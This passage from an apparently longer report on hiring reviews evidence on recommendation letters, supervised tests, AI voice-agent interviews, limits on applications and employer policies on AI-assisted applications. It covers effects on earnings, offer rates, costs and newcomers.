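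Kessler and Sara Heller of the University of Michigan tested recommendation letters with young people who had taken part in New York City's summer jobs programme. They chose at random who would be eligible for a letter. Supervisors then picked those they thought deserved one and answered a short survey about each, and the researchers turned the positive answers into letters. Receiving a letter raised earnings by an estimated 4.9% over four years. Kessler has elsewhere quoted gains of 10% to 15%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Because supervisors didn't write the letters themselves, employers can't have been responding to how carefully a supervisor wrote.

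A recommendation is more useful when the person who signs it has a reputation to protect with the employer, like a professor who sends students to the same firms every year. A supervisor who will never deal with the new employer again risks much less. The same reasoning applies to referrals by current employees, who have to face their colleagues if the hire goes badly. Applicants can also use AI to forge a recommendation, so an employer who relies on one should call the person who signed it.

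Recommendations and referrals favor applicants who already know the right people. Applicants who have a recommendation letter may not use it. When Kessler invited some of the young people to apply for a short job with him, only 41% of those with a letter included it, although the researchers had sent them five printed copies and an electronic one.

### Work samples and supervised tests

A sample of someone's work is good evidence if the employer knows who did it. *AI Has Broken Hiring* describes how Lunar, a software company, used to ask internship applicants for small code samples, which separated people who knew the basics from people who hoped to become developers. Applicants could always have asked a friend to write the code, but, as with letters, this kind of cheating was limited by how much time a friend would give. By late 2023, applications generated with ChatGPT had become a concern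 at Lunar.

*Performance Manipulation* (2026) uses a model to argue that employers can't tell strong candidates from weak ones when a test consists of routine work that AI can do for them. It proposes testing the creative parts of a job, where a candidate's own ability still makes a difference. Employers would have to keep changing these tests as AI improves. AI may also help people learn faster, so in the model, tests permanently stop distinguishing candidates only if AI improves more quickly than it speeds up human learning.

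Employers can instead forbid AI and watch the candidate work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that tests without AI may restore the value of a signal, and Galdin recommends live tests and short trial contracts in Dartmouth Tuck's article. The advice is sensible, but neither source measures how well people who pass such tests later do the job. A test without AI may also measure the wrong skill if the job involves working with AI all day.

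Tests take up applicants' time as well as the employer's. If an employer gives a three-hour assignment to 100 applicants, the applicants spend 300 hours on it in total, and 95 of them may get nothing in return. Giving it to only five finalists cuts the total to 15 hours, but the employer needs another way to choose the five. Long assignments are hardest on people with full-time jobs or children, and few people can leave a secure job for a trial contract.

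### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Bluffing is harder in an interview than in a letter because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Interviews used to come late in hiring because they take so much of the employer's time. AI voice agents, which hold conversations over the phone, could let employers interview nearly every applicant.

Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Applicants didn't need a cover letter. They applied in person or through an online form, and those whose forms had too little detail were screened out. About 95% of applications qualified for the experiment, whereas Chait says about 5% usually lead to an interview.

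The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Both interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics in 10 to 20 minutes. The AI interviewer disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Applicants then took a half-hour test of language and reasoning, and a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

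| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

In Jabarian and Henkel's counts, 82% of those who started the job were still there a month later, whether or not AI had interviewed them. The retention figure is higher for AI interviews because more people started the job, not because they stayed longer. This is still good for the firm, since it hired more people from the same number of applicants. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

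The AI agent may have done better because it was more thorough. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for human recruiters, who more often ended the conversation early. Jabarian and Henkel also cite earlier research showing that structured interviews tend to identify talent better than unstructured ones.

Another possible reason is how recruiters judged the interviews. In one group they assessed people they had interviewed themselves, and in the other they worked from recordings and transcripts of AI interviews. They gave the AI-interviewed applicants slightly higher marks, and relied less on the interview and more on the language test when deciding whether to hire them. Some of the extra offers may therefore have come from recruiters being more generous to people they hadn't met.

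The AI agent did not speed up hiring. Applicants were interviewed sooner, but the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Technical failures affected 7% of the AI interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to an AI.

Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview costs about $1.30 at the cheapest prices, compared with $2.48 for a human one in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one. Interviewing all 250 applicants for a job in a high-wage country would therefore cost about $325 with AI and $1,600 with people. These totals exclude a set-up fee, which they put at $10,000, and the time recruiters spend reviewing the results. At the highest AI price they consider, $3.03 per interview, AI would never save money in a low-wage country.

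Customer service is a favourable case for this method because talking on the phone is most of the job, so the interview doubles as a work sample. In *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had no part in the analysis. There is also some evidence from more skilled work. In *Better Together* (2025), software developers chosen through an AI-led interview had a final-interview pass rate about 20 percentage points higher than those chosen by résumé.

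### Who gains from AI interviews

Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer, probably in large part because it could call at any time. The share was 82% among those who applied online, some of whom chose while talking to the AI agent, and 69% among those who came in person and were asked by a recruiter.

Applicants who chose an AI interviewer did slightly worse on the tests than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language compared with 3.37. An employer could use the choice as a signal of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this, based on the same experiment. If firms ignore the choice, applicants pick whichever interviewer makes them look better, and firms hire more weak candidates. If firms consider the choice, they hire more accurately, and weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned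 interviewers at random.

In some interviews, applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found in a field experiment that this format deters some applicants. AI scoring of the recordings rated women and under-represented minorities higher than human evaluators did, and predicted later employment better. In the Philippines, about 3% of surveyed applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human, but few applicants answered the survey.

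Remote interviews are also vulnerable to AI, and Jabarian and Henkel list reading from a script among the problems a voice agent has to handle.

### Limited applications and scarce signals of interest

Tests and interviews mostly measure ability. To gauge an applicant's interest, an employer can use a signal that takes no effort to send but can be sent only a few times by each applicant.

Suppose a candidate can flag two of 40 employers, and a flag raises the chance of an interview by ten percentage points. The candidate values an interview at 100 with one firm, 80 with another and 30 with each of the rest. A flag is therefore worth 10 at the favourite firm, 8 at the next and 3 anywhere else, so the candidate flags the top two. Those two firms can then believe that the candidate is keen. If flags were unlimited, the candidate would flag all 40 firms, and none would learn anything. AI does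 not change this, because it cannot give the candidate more flags.

Candidates won't always flag their favourite firm. If it almost never interviews people like them, a flag might raise their chance by only one percentage point, so they would do better to use the flag on another firm. A flag therefore shows that the candidate wants the job and thinks they have a realistic chance, which makes it a weak signal of fit too.

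Economists on the academic job market can send a few such signals to university departments, according to *A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets* (2026). American hospitals use them to choose which new doctors to interview for training posts. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025) reports that applicants get five signals in family medicine and 30 in orthopaedic surgery. If 100 applicants spread their signals evenly over 50 programmes, each programme would receive ten signals if applicants had five each, and 60 if they had 30 each. With 30 each, a signal shows only mild interest, but the lack of one strongly suggests that the applicant prefers other programmes. Little is known about how many signals work best, according to the same paper.

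Job sites can also limit applications directly. In an experiment reported in *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024), an online labor market stopped accepting applications for some jobs after a set number, unless the employer clicked a button to allow more. The number of applicants fell by 11%, with no detectable effect on whether employers hired or how well the match turned out. If hiring stays the same, 11% fewer applicants should make each application about 12% more likely to succeed. Horton and Vasserman's slides for *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* give a gain of 17%. However, the cap shuts out late applicants whether or not they are keen, which would favor automatic application tools.

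Charging for applications makes people choose more carefully. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* studied an online labor market that introduced these charges. Workers sent fewer bids, concentrated on jobs that suited them and put more effort into standing out. They also became more cautious, applying less often for jobs that needed unfamiliar skills or came from employers who spoke another language. Any charge is also a greater burden on poorer applicants.

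Freelancer.com limits how many bids a worker can make each month, but a bid is still a poor signal of interest because workers can pay for a higher limit. An ordinary employer can't limit how many signals of interest an applicant sends, because it can't tell how many other firms the applicant has contacted. A job board could track this if it stopped people from opening several accounts.

### Banning or permitting AI help

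Employers can also try to keep cover letters informative by restricting the use of AI. In early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, required applicants for all kinds of roles to agree not to use AI assistants in their applications, as 404 Media reported in *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*. The company wanted to understand applicants' interest in Anthropic "without mediation through an AI system" and to judge how well they communicated unaided (Fortune, 2025).

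Recruiters can't reliably recognise AI text, so a ban on using AI in applications mostly restrains honest applicants. Anthropic changed its policy in July 2025. Its page *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write the first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it. They may not have Claude write their answers from scratch or invent experience, and they must complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

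Fortune suggested that Anthropic changed course because the ban was hard to enforce and because the company itself uses Claude in hiring, for example to write job descriptions and interview questions. Anthropic says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions.

Much like the clarity view, the new rule treats the application as a place to set out facts clearly. Anthropic can't check who wrote the first draft, just as it couldn't enforce the ban, and the rule for take-home tests also relies on trust. It can see much of what the applicant is doing only in live interviews. Anthropic is an unusual employer, but any firm that permits AI in letters has the same reason to put more weight on the stages it can watch.

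### Whether newcomers lose most

Cui and colleagues worry that the shift from letters to reviews may favor established workers over newcomers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of experienced applicants would do a job well, but only 20 of 100 newcomers would. An employer who knows nothing else prefers experienced applicants. If 20 of every 30 newcomers who send a tailored letter are suited to the job, the employer does better to interview those newcomers. When everyone can send a tailored letter, a newcomer's chance of being suited returns to one in five, and the employer stops interviewing newcomers, including the 20 good ones.

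A short supervised test could bring newcomers back into consideration. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers are suited to the job. If 80% of the suited and 10% of the others pass, that leaves 16 suited and eight unsuited people, so two-thirds are suited, the same share as with the letters. Qian and Yu report that a 2026 paper by Ashlagi and others reached a similar conclusion, that a fairly cheap extra assessment restores opportunities for inexperienced applicants. Qian and Yu propose two routes. The employer accepts people with strong records without asking for a report, and lets some of the others qualify by submitting a good one. The second route fills few jobs when applicants vary widely in their ability to manipulate reports, but it captures nearly all the benefit that reports can still provide.

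The evidence that newcomers have lost work is weaker than the theory. Galdin and Silbert reported a 7% fall in their chances of getting work, but that figure comes from a simulation. On the real site, the number of competing applications also doubled, and newcomers, who rank low on the list, were the most likely to go unread. That may have hurt them more than less informative letters did.

Letters also always favored newcomers who were fluent, well-coached writers. ChatGPT helped the weakest letters most in the Dutch contest, and the error-correcting assistant in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues helped people find work, all of them new to the site. Such tools help newcomers who are good at the job but write badly, and they remove an advantage from those who could write an unusually careful letter.

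On Freelancer.com, workers who wrote careful proposals also did better work. The proposals therefore reflected more than coaching, and good newcomers probably suffered once employers could no longer judge workers by them. Nobody has shown the same link for graduate jobs, where letters may have reflected coaching more than ability. Almost all applicants for those jobs are newcomers, so employers who rely on records instead will compare degrees and internships, which also depend partly on money and connections.
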